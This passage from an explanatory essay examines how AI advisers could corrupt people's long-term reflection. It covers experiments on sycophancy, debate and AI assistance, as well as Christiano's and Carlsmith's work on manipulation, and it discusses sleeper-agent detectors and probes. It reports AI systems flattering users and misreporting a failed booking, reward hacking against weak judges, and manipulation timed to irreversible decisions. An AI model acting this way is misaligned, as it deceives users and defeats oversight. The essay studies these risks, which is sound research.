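The effects were smaller but still clear for people's own conflicts, which they knew more about. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. It also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why people felt less need to apologise.

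*Science* published the work in March 2026 with an additional experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports in *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* that telling people the reply came from an AI made no difference. Participants also rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery.

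Cheng and colleagues compared two AIs with each other, so their results don't show how either compares with getting no advice. Some of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic AI making people less sure of themselves. They also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, and an angry person may feel differently a week later, whether or not they had talked to a chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from what they were first inclined to choose, although most experts in a survey had predicted the reverse. The AI was sycophantic, and offered more points in favour of people's first inclination than against it. But it also told them things they hadn't considered, which usually influenced them more than the sycophancy did.

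Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, so in both studies a more flattering AI left people closer to their starting view. The results differ on whether people prefer a more sycophantic AI. Schwardmann's participants did not, and neither did Naveed and Fain's when they compared flattering versions with a default model. People may like flattery mainly when the question is whether they behaved badly.

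Demand matters because a flattering adviser can restore people's certainty each time it starts to fade, if they keep returning. The evidence on whether this happens is thin and mixed. Cheng and colleagues recorded people's intention to return, not actual visits. In Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI more often in daily life moved further from their first inclinations, though one would expect them to move less if heavy use made people more set in their views. But these people chose to use AI often and may differ from others in many ways.

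### What a longer trial would show

The 1-point shift after eight weeks is compatible with very different results after several years. Suppose a chatbot pushes an opinion by d points each week, and a share f of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. After n weeks the total is

d(1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f).

If nothing fades, f is 1 and the total is n × d, which grows for as long as the pushes continue. If f is less than 1, the total can never exceed d / (1 − f). For example, an effect that keeps 40 per cent of its size after a month keeps about 81 per cent after a week. The limit on the total is then about five times the weekly push, and the total reaches most of that limit within eight weeks.

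Influence can also level off through *saturation*, when the chatbot has used up its good arguments or has already moved everyone who was open to them. The table compares these possibilities, along with a mixture in which six-sevenths of each push fades at the rate just given and the remaining seventh is permanent, as the ten-month follow-up loosely suggests. All four cases are made up and chosen to match a 1-point shift after eight weeks.

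| Pattern | 8 weeks | 1 year | 5 years | Six months after a one-year trial ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady accumulation | 1 | 6.5 | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| Fading | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Saturation at 5 points | 1 | 3.8 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Fading, with a lasting seventh | 1 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 1.5 |

The eight-week result therefore neither rules out slow accumulation nor supports it. A year-long trial with the same number of people could probably distinguish steady accumulation from simple fading, because accumulation would be about 5 points ahead by then. It could not reliably distinguish simple fading from fading in which a seventh of the influence lasts, because those would differ by only 1.3 points.

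Fading and saturation are also hard to tell apart while the chatbot is running, because both make the curve flatten. After it stops, a fading effect disappears but a saturated one remains. A useful trial would therefore measure opinions several times during the year and again months after the end. It would also record how often each person discussed the topic, to distinguish a weak influence on everyone from a strong influence on a few.

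Even that trial would fall far short of testing how influence affects reflection. The experiments described here measured political opinions, donations, belief in conspiracy theories and feelings about a quarrel, and the longest follow-up was ten months. None tracked basic values, such as how much someone cares about strangers or animals, over years. Basic values may be harder to change than an opinion about a policy, but they may also be slower to recover.

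The AI systems in these experiments also followed fixed instructions. Developers had not trained them over a long period on the person they were talking to, and the systems had no reason to accept a worse result this month for a better one next year. A system that planned over the whole period could learn which arguments worked on a particular person and repeat them just as their effect was fading. It could also spend its first months earning trust. The table's assumption of a constant weekly push would then be wrong, because later pushes could be stronger than early ones.

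Influence that fades can still have lasting results if someone acts on it before it fades. The donations in the fundraising experiment were real, even though the persuasion had worn off by the next opportunity to give. If someone ends a friendship while a chatbot has them convinced they are right, they may not get the friendship back when the certainty passes. Fading opinions are also a poor guide to what people do, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

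The most important action in the chain of trust is choosing a successor. Even if an AI's influence on each person levels off after a small shift, that person will tend to choose a future self who is a little further in the same direction, and the AI will then influence that future self in the same way. The chain could therefore keep shifting with every handover, even though the AI never moves any one person far.

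## Whether longer and better-supported reflection protects people

The people in the chain could stop this drift if they noticed it, and would have advantages that most of the evaluators described so far lacked. The freelancers who accepted invented quotations had three minutes per answer, while someone who reflects for years can return to an argument a month later, read its sources and ask a second AI to argue against it. Researchers have tested several kinds of help like this, nearly always on questions with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the help worked.

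### Two advisers instead of one

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. They reasoned that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

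*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results on debate as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer reading questions from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues later used. Khan and colleagues got much better results in 2024 by showing the passage to the debaters and hiding it from the judge. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and the judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Training for persuasion had the opposite effect in the simulated trials, where a lone prosecutor argued and nobody challenged its inventions.

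The hidden passage probably explains much of this success, since the debaters could supply facts the judge needed. When Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in another 2024 study, AI judges did not reliably do better with debate than when they answered alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps an AI judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

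People who reflect on their values will already have opinions, so it matters whether debate works on people who start out committed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Participants judged claims about the disease in sessions of about 11 minutes, during which they could question either one adviser or two opposing ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one.

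The results for the single adviser show how much depended on whether it was right:

| The single adviser argued for | Judges who began right and stayed right | Judges who began wrong and became right |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Advisers arguing for the wrong answer talked people out of a correct one about half the time. Across the sessions, judges finished with the right answer 84 per cent of the time after hearing an adviser who was right, and 37 per cent of the time after hearing one who was wrong. If people had responded in the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would have done better than they did with debate as long as the adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Debate therefore makes judges somewhat less accurate than a reliable adviser would, but prevents many of the errors an unreliable one would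 cause.

Debate also protected some judges better than others. Among those who accepted the consensus, a right answer became a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of sessions with debate and 22.9 per cent with a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues found no such reliable difference among the sceptics.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each got three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after advice from a single adviser. The debate group's gain was statistically significant, but the group had started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, that group had about 90 people, too few for a final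 score of 57.6 per cent to be clearly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether discussion helps. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Combining people's separate answers worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people's votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Ten minutes of discussion is very different from years of argument within a community, but the discussion result does not support the idea that discussion by itself corrects mistakes.

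Discussion among AI judges could make their judgments worse. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven judges, gave some of them a false general belief, and let them deliberate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they varied the models and personas together, so either could explain the difference. Still, a person who consults several AI advisers with similar training may be getting much less independent advice than it seems.

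### Help that people follow too readily

An assistant can also help without arguing for a side. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of several people 71.3 per cent. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

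The researchers then tried ten kinds of AI help for the people checking those sentences. When the assistant showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, they used its help well where the assistant was right without being misled where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions of the assistant that pushed a conclusion became harmful. A well-designed assistant may therefore not stay well designed through years of use, although the change here was partly because people had become better at the task themselves.

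*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people had less to contribute. It compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long texts, scientific problems and deception. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. On the questions where the AI was least sure, human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent when people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This was about the same as the AI's own accuracy of 37.7 per cent.

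Most of this improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The help made people's answers more like the AI's, so it did not reliably protect them from the AI's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts where the AI was unsure. This added 25 points on reading questions but nothing on three sets of questions about detecting deception. They suspect the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic but missed whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Someone could similarly check an AI's moral argument step by step and still overlook that the AI had chosen the steps to lead to a particular conclusion.

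### Critics trained against the judge

In all these experiments, the advisers followed instructions and had not been trained on the people they advised. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested training that rewards both sides for winning. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems, a second copy criticised them, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

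Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in other cases of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start. The solver's accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with a best result of 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain from adding a critic, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

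This is good evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge from a stronger model, but only if the opponent's arguments are kept short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that training models to debate probably leads them to exploit the judge by default. With that limit, however, a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

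Human listeners may have a similar weakness, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested lost its 4.1-point lead over practised debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. People who reflect with AI help could impose the same restriction by asking for short arguments and taking their time over them, but they might not, because a long and fluent answer seems more helpful.

Christiano and colleagues expected this sort of protection to have limits. For their SmartVault example, they recommend precautions such as installing more cameras and asking evaluators to pay closer attention. But they don't want to rely on these precautions, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every sensor at once.

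### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Long reflection also relies on people knowing what they concluded earlier, and people can be bad at this. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most people explained a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers call *choice blindness*.

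In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the swap with the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. Participants reported nothing wrong in 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four.

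That headline figure exaggerates how completely people were fooled. Wu had AI models classify the explanations, and checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself, which the person reported | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people described their real choice even though the other response was on the screen. They may have remembered their choice and not looked closely at the page. The only clear evidence that people adopted the false choice as their own comes from the 21 per cent of cases where they praised specific features of the response they had rejected. One person picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended a muddled response that called Lucifer a planet, describing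 it as specific and accurate.

Wu argues that the distinction does not matter to a developer, who receives the same wrong label either way. It matters a great deal for reflection, however, because someone who still remembers their real choice can recover it. The stakes were also low, since people have little reason to defend a preference between two short chatbot texts. People catch swaps more often when their moral attitudes are involved, and in an experiment that Wu cites, they noticed between a third and a half of those swaps at the time.

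Even so, people missed at least half of the reversals of their own moral views. Wu also cites evidence that the false choices can persist, since swapped faces affected people's later preferences and reversed political answers affected how they intended to vote. An AI that helps someone reflect for years would probably keep notes and summarise earlier conclusions. If a summary misreported one of them, the person might well accept the false version and give reasons for it. A record that the AI can't edit would be an easy defence, provided the person consulted it.

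### Questions without an answer key

Every result so far depends on somebody knowing the right answer. Carro and colleagues chose scientific questions for this reason. They explain that a debate on a subjective question could show whether judges changed their minds, but not whether they judged any better. Kenton and colleagues list value judgements among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but they tested their own methods on mathematics.

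Debate might still help with value questions by correcting the facts they depend on and making sure people hear the other side. But the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute doesn't apply when neither side has lied. If a debate persuades someone that future people matter less than present ones, we cannot use a score to determine whether it has enlightened or misled them.

One response is that the answer to a value question is whatever a person would conclude after good enough reflection. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examines this view in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). The view holds that something is valuable, relative to a person, because an idealised version of that person would value it. It is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their values, for instance when a desire rests on a false belief or on a wish to impress a friend, and because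 it doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of anyone. It is also close to the thinking behind indirect normativity.

The main difficulty Carlsmith raises is how to choose the process of idealisation. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or bad logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She might regard it as brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Whether she should value her own interests above all then depends on whether the right process includes reading the novel.

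One possible test for a corrupting influence is whether it would have worked whatever its content. The test catches some manipulation, since there is reason to distrust a speaker who could convince an audience of anything, but it fails as a definition. People become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that corruption. An influence might also be objectionable even though it works for only one message.

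Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the process:

- *Find one that is best for everybody*, such as giving a person all the relevant information. Taking in that much would turn the person into something very alien, whose enthusiasms the original person might not understand. Information alone also doesn't settle how to weigh one value against another.
- *Use the process the person now favours.* People are often undecided about this, and they can be wrong about it too. Someone might favour a process that locks in their present views before they learn anything.
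- *Use the process the person would favour after idealisation.* This is circular, and many bad processes would pass. A brainwashed person can sincerely describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

The definition of corrupted deliberation used here follows the second approach and has the same weakness. It gives the same result whether the altruist refuses the novel out of wisdom or out of fear.

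The chain of trust handles the third problem better than it might seem to. A brainwashed person's approval of the brainwashing is worthless because it comes afterwards. In the chain, the person looks one day ahead and decides whether to trust the result before the change happens. This rules out any sudden conversion that today's self would reject. It protects less against the gradual drift described earlier, since each self approves only one small step.

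Carlsmith allows that different processes of reflection might converge on similar values, or at least agree in rejecting some options. For example, few plausible versions of anybody would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But he concludes that it is better to treat idealised selves as advisers than as authorities, and that people partly have to create their values by choosing, because there may be no settled answer for reflection to discover.

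If Carlsmith is right that no answer is correct in advance, it is harder to say what corruption damages, since the person has no correct answer to lose. Corruption could still take away the person's own part in choosing. An adviser that exploits a weakness to make someone's choice for them has taken something from them, even if several other choices would have been equally good. On this view the idea of corruption is still meaningful, but researchers have no quantity to measure.

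### Protecting deliberation from competition

The second half of the problem is that people don't reflect alone. Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* distinguishes deliberation, in which people learn, talk and work out what they want, from competition, in which they make money, campaign and fight. Competition pushes people towards views and AI systems that help them win, which may not be the ones they would choose on reflection. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI could separate the two by competing on people's behalf while they deliberate, much as in the chain of trust.

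Christiano imagines this as a slow, fairly ordinary process in which people talk, raise children and change themselves cautiously, even if technology would let them change much faster. The slow pace is meant to protect people by giving them time to check each step.

Christiano acknowledges that persuasion is the main difficulty. If Alice and Bob deliberate together, they can learn from each other, but each can also try to manipulate the other, perhaps with an AI's help. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but they would lose the chance to learn from each other and might return as enemies. They could agree not to manipulate each other, but such an agreement is hard to define or enforce. Christiano offers no clean solution and expects the result to be messy.

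Wei Dai has argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, whose values may also fail in unfamiliar situations or under deliberate attack. This leads to two objections in the discussion of Christiano's essay. The first is that Alice may have no way to tell whether Bob, or Bob's AI, is arguing in good faith. If persuasion becomes powerful enough, small groups whose members trust each other could still deliberate, but outsiders would not dare listen to what they had learned.

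The second objection is that competition may be why people have deliberated well. Today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment, and Wei Dai suggests that they spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. If so, few people may know how to deliberate well without that pressure. Christiano partly agrees, and worries that nothing would ever force communities with bad habits of thought to "snap out of it".

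The historical claim is plausible for beliefs about how the world works, because a society that is wrong about metallurgy or medicine is at a disadvantage. It is weaker for values, because the values that lose out in competition aren't necessarily worse. Removing competition would therefore remove both a check on factual mistakes and a source of pressure on values. A protected community might still test its factual beliefs in other ways, such as by making forecasts and scoring them.

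The two also disagree about how much is at stake. Wei Dai thinks that failures of deliberation could easily cost more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses a loss of about 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10 per cent from harder ones. Both figures are intuitions, and the experiments on debate and assistance can't show which is closer to the truth, because they measure whether people get facts right within an hour.

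### A small risk repeated every day

Christiano's essay includes a character, Charlie, who isn't very careful and who will sooner or later do something disastrous if the deliberation goes on long enough. A simple model shows how quickly that kind of risk can build up. Suppose that on each day there is a chance c that a person's deliberation becomes corrupted, that nobody notices, and that the damage is permanent. If the days are independent, the share of chains still uncorrupted after n days is

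(1 − c)ⁿ.

With a 1 per cent daily chance of failure, only about 2.6 per cent of chains would survive a year. With a 0.01 per cent chance, about 96 per cent would survive one year and 69 per cent would survive ten.

Permanent corruption is a harsh assumption, because people do recover from bad influences. Suppose instead that a corrupted person has a chance r of recovering each day. The share of corrupted chains, x, then settles where new corruption balances recovery, so that c(1 − x) = rx. This gives

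x = c / (c + r).

If the chance of corruption is 1 per cent and the chance of recovery is 10 per cent, the long-run share of corrupted chains, x, is 0.01/0.11, or about 9 per cent. Nearly every chain would become corrupted many times over the years, but on a typical day about nine in ten would be sound.

| Daily chance of corruption | Sound after 1 year, no recovery | Sound after 10 years, no recovery | Sound after 100 years, no recovery | Sound on a typical day, with 10% daily recovery |
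|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | Almost none | Almost none | 91% |
| 0.1% | 69% | 2.6% | Almost none | 99% |
| 0.01% | 96% | 69% | 2.6% | 99.9% |

These figures are illustrative. No study measures the daily chance that a person's values become corrupted or the rate at which they recover. Neither rate can be calculated from the experiments described so far, which measured outcomes such as the drop in accuracy after a conversation with a bad adviser and the fading of a political opinion.

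The model is still useful for comparing remedies. Over long periods, the ability to recover matters more than a low rate of corruption. A chain with a 1 per cent daily risk of corruption and good recovery is sound more often than one with a 0.01 per cent risk and no recovery, once the second has run for about three years. But good recovery must cover every kind of corruption. If one corruption in 100 is permanent, the first chain still has about a 0.01 per cent daily risk of permanent corruption, and roughly three such chains in ten would suffer it within ten years. Among the avoidable failures, Christiano worries most about one of this kind, that people will become able to lock in a bad view.

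The risk might also fall as people grow wiser. If it started at 0.01 per cent a day and halved every year, about 93 per cent of chains would never become corrupted, however long they ran. Christiano and colleagues hope that each self is a little wiser than the last, which amounts to hoping that the risk falls fast enough. The risk could equally rise if people came to trust their AI advisers more and check them less.

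The weakest assumption is that corruption happens at random. An adversary who could choose the moment would not need to corrupt someone for long. Suppose an AI can distort a person's judgement on only one day a year. The chance that their judgement is distorted on a typical day is about 0.3 per cent, but that low average does not protect them if the AI picks the day on which they choose a successor or make some other irreversible decision. One AI system might also advise millions of people. Their errors would then be correlated, and averaging the verdicts of many possible selves would not cancel a mistake that they all share.

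A waiting period would make this kind of attack harder. If people had to confirm every irreversible decision 30 days later, and a distorted judgement had a 10 per cent chance of recovering each day, they would still support only about 4 per cent of the distorted decisions. But that figure assumes that the adversary stops influencing them during the month. If it continued, they would sincerely confirm the decision.

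## Whether honest answers to narrow questions would expose the influence

People who sincerely confirm a distorted decision can't protect themselves, but an AI advising them might know what happened. Narrow elicitation would make that AI answer clear questions honestly, and if an answer exposed the influence, people in the chain of trust could catch it in time. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to work in the hardest cases. They say narrow elicitation doesn't cover *subtle manipulation*, which changes someone's later conclusions without doing anything they would recognise as harm.

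### Safe and still manipulated

Suppose a person asks an AI whether she will be safe and still really herself tomorrow. An honest answer would not tell her whether a conversation that afternoon will have pushed her towards a view she would never have endorsed. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus that has almost no visible effects in the short run but completely changes its victim's values in the long run. In both cases, an AI could truthfully say that the person is safe and well.

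The gap comes from how narrow elicitation treats causes. The method is meant to separate the ordinary explanation of what people see from other explanations that would look the same. One of the report's examples is a strawberry on a plate. If an AI built the object atom by atom, whether it counts as a strawberry is a matter of definition, which the AI need not settle. But people can ask where the object came from. If someone picked it from a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, people can trace its history back to a time before the AI did anything unusual. Christiano and colleagues hope people can check human reflection in a similar way.

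A manipulative conversation would pass this check, because conversations are part of ordinary life. People can't explain in detail why one remark changes a mind and another doesn't, so they treat the difference as chance. An AI that answers in their terms may also call it chance, even if someone chose every word for its effect. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish random noise from a plan that works for reasons the person doesn't understand.

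An AI with a more ambitious kind of honesty would tell people whenever something had influenced them in a way they wouldn't approve of. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they explore could produce such an AI. They instead look for a defence that doesn't require anyone to detect manipulation.

### The ten-second advertisement

In their main example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. An AI that takes its goal from her conclusions after reflection will count this as an excellent outcome and help her make paperclips. It has no reason to warn her about the advertisement.

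The proposed answer is to judge the outcome from her position before she saw any advertisement. She could have seen many different ones, and since she didn't know how any of them would affect her values, she had no strong preference among them and would have been equally willing to trust any of the future selves who saw them. Nearly all those selves think a life spent on paperclips is a bad outcome, and only the one who saw the marketer's choice disagrees. The AI should therefore go by the average opinion of all the selves who looked equally good in advance.

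Suppose a viewer could see any one of 1,000 advertisements, and only one of them would convert her to wanting a life of making paperclips. Her converted self rates that life at 10 and her old plans at 0, while each of the other 999 possible selves rates paperclips at 0 and the old plans at 8. An AI that listens only to the converted self will choose paperclips. An AI that averages the ratings of all 1,000 selves will support the old plans, which average 7.99 against 0.01 for paperclips, even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked or that it was manipulative.

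Asking whether somebody chose an advertisement for its effect on the viewer would not help her pick out the one that would change her life. People may already understand this simpler question, but the honest answer would be yes for almost every advertisement, and for many books and friendly arguments too.

### Where the averaging breaks down

Christiano and colleagues call this approach their best guess and say that making it precise raises many complications. One is that the AI has to answer *counterfactual* questions about what the person would have thought if events had gone differently. This is manageable when the AI's own choice makes the difference, because an AI that plans already compares the results of its possible actions. But here the marketer made the choice, so the AI has to imagine another agent acting differently, and it is unclear which alternatives should count. If the marketer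 had rejected this advertisement, he would probably have used the next most effective one, so averaging over the advertisements he might realistically have chosen could mean averaging over mostly converted selves. Christiano and colleagues think such questions could remain open even after someone solves narrow elicitation.

The AI may also be less capable than the attacker. To choose the advertisement, the marketer had to predict its effect five years ahead. An equally capable AI could make the same prediction and see that the converted self is an exception. An AI that never suspected an attacker would offer no protection. Christiano and colleagues think the most likely case is in between, where the AI knows that attackers exist and roughly what they want, but can't work out which actions they considered. Such an AI might still predict that people exposed to the marketer will tend to become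 keen on paperclips and that others won't. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible, though far from certain, that such general reasoning would be enough.

Another difficulty is that some rare conditions are good for people. Christiano and colleagues imagine that humans can reason soundly over many years only in air of a particular composition and pressure. In slightly different air they go mad, too slowly for an observer to notice. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them. It would then treat normal air like the marketer's advertisement, as a rare condition that leads to an unusual conclusion, and treat madness as the proper result of reflection.

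To avoid this, they treat the average only as a presumption that other reasons can override. A good reason is that a situation closely resembles the conditions in which humans have always lived. It isn't enough that the situation would have arisen by default, because an adversary may have arranged the default. The AI could keep people in familiar conditions, or agree with other AI systems to change things slowly, without needing to know why strange air is harmful.

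Preferring familiar conditions makes more sense for the air people breathe than for the ideas they hear. In a society that takes slavery for granted, a person who happens to hear a convincing argument against it is also a rare version of herself with an unusual conclusion. If the method averaged over her possible selves, those who never heard the argument would outvote her, and the preference for familiar conditions would favor them too. The method protects people from rare manipulation partly by making them slow to accept rare insights.

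It also fails when manipulation is common. With the scores used above, paperclips outscore the old plans once more than 44 per cent of the possible advertisements convert the viewer. A single marketer is unlikely to achieve that, but a widely used AI assistant might. If the same overly agreeable assistant advises a person in every possible tomorrow, nearly all her possible selves will share its bias, so it won't stand out. Most experiments on today's models concern tendencies like this, which affect many users at once.

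### A judge who lives elsewhere

The AI in this proposal judges its plans by how happy future people would be with the results. Making those people easy to please could be much simpler than earning money for them in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to separate the person who judges a possible world from the people who live in it. They connect this idea with Tom Everitt's 2018 work on "decoupled" reinforcement learning.

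For example, suppose an AI can either earn its owner a fortune or talk her into being content with nothing. She would rate the fortune at 6. She would rate having nothing at 9 if the AI had persuaded her, but at 2 otherwise. If the owner in each world rates her own world, persuasion scores higher, 9 to 6. If the unpersuaded owner rates both worlds, the fortune scores higher, 6 to 2. She can rate the world she isn't in by asking the AI to predict what would happen there.

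One serious complication, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that the judge may have different preferences from everyone in the world she is judging. She might rate a world lower for changes that its people had good reasons to make. Separation also fails if the AI has already influenced the judge.

Training on user ratings does the opposite of what they recommend, since the person rating the model has just been talking to it. Paid annotators avoid part of this problem when they judge answers to other people's questions, because the model then gains nothing by changing what its users want. It can still gain by misleading the annotators, much as the models trained by Wen and colleagues misled people who had no personal stake in the answers.

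### One test for present-day cases

Christiano and colleagues were thinking about AI far more capable than today's, but their distinction suggests a test for existing problems, which is whether there is a question people already understand whose honest answer would reveal the problem. The verdicts in the table are inferences from how the experiments worked, not experimental results, and the researchers who ran the experiments have not endorsed them.

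| Case | A question people understand | Would an honest answer reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot announces a booking that failed | Did the booking go through? | Yes |
| A shop's chatbot claims a feature that its product table rules out | Does the table list this feature? | Yes |
| A chatbot follows instructions to argue covertly about a policy | Has anyone told you to argue for a side? | Yes |
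| An assistant misreports what someone concluded last year | Is this what I wrote? | Yes, if it has the original |
| A model defends a wrong answer | Is this answer right? | Only if the model knows it is wrong |
| A chatbot praises a weak poem | Is my poem good? | Not reliably |
| A feed gradually changes someone's taste | Has the feed changed what I like? | Probably not |

The booking failure is the easiest case, because the model had received the error message and everyone knows what a booking is. But an honest answer helps only if somebody asks the question. An honest answer to "Can you book this for me?" would also have exposed the model's other tactic, talking users out of their trips, though a user who has just heard about bad weather in New York has no particular reason to ask. Developers could have a monitoring system ask the model a standard list of such questions after every conversation.

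### When the model may not know

Asking a model whether its answer is right won't help if the model is mistaken too. To find out what information a model contains, researchers look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether, for example, a statement is true. They measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

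Wen and colleagues tested a detector developed by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The detector uses two short texts in which a person asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers yes in one text and no in the other. The difference between the model's activations for the two texts gives a direction, and the detector measures how far the activations for a new response, such as a program, point in that direction. It had achieved an AUROC of 99.3 per cent on a *sleeper agent*, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

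Wen and colleagues tried to improve the detector by adding a small neural network and searching for the best settings. The detector still did little better than guessing on their own model, which nobody had trained to mislead. They conclude that a detector that works on deliberately corrupted models may not work on models that become misleading by accident.

That is a fair warning to developers, but the result doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The sleeper agent had learned to behave differently when the trigger appeared, which gave the detector a clear difference to find. A model that writes a broken program may have tried to write a working one and failed. The critique on ICLR Blogposts found that the reading model had usually seen too little of the story, so it may have had nothing to reveal. In that case, even a perfect detector of its knowledge could not have told its right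 answers from its wrong ones.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, offer a way to tell these possibilities apart. They asked a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, although half of the conclusions didn't follow. A probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like concealment.

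Most of that knowledge was present in the model's ordinary output. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a score, and the lead of "yes" over "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions. This lead alone gave an AUROC of 89 per cent. The model always said yes only because "yes" was ahead in every case. When the researchers required a larger lead before counting an answer as yes, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. They distinguish three conditions:

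- *Miscalibrated*: the output scores contain the right information, but the model leans so far towards one answer that it always gives it.
- *Concealed*: a probe can find the information in the activations, but the output scores don't contain it.
- *Absent*: neither the probe nor the output scores contain it.

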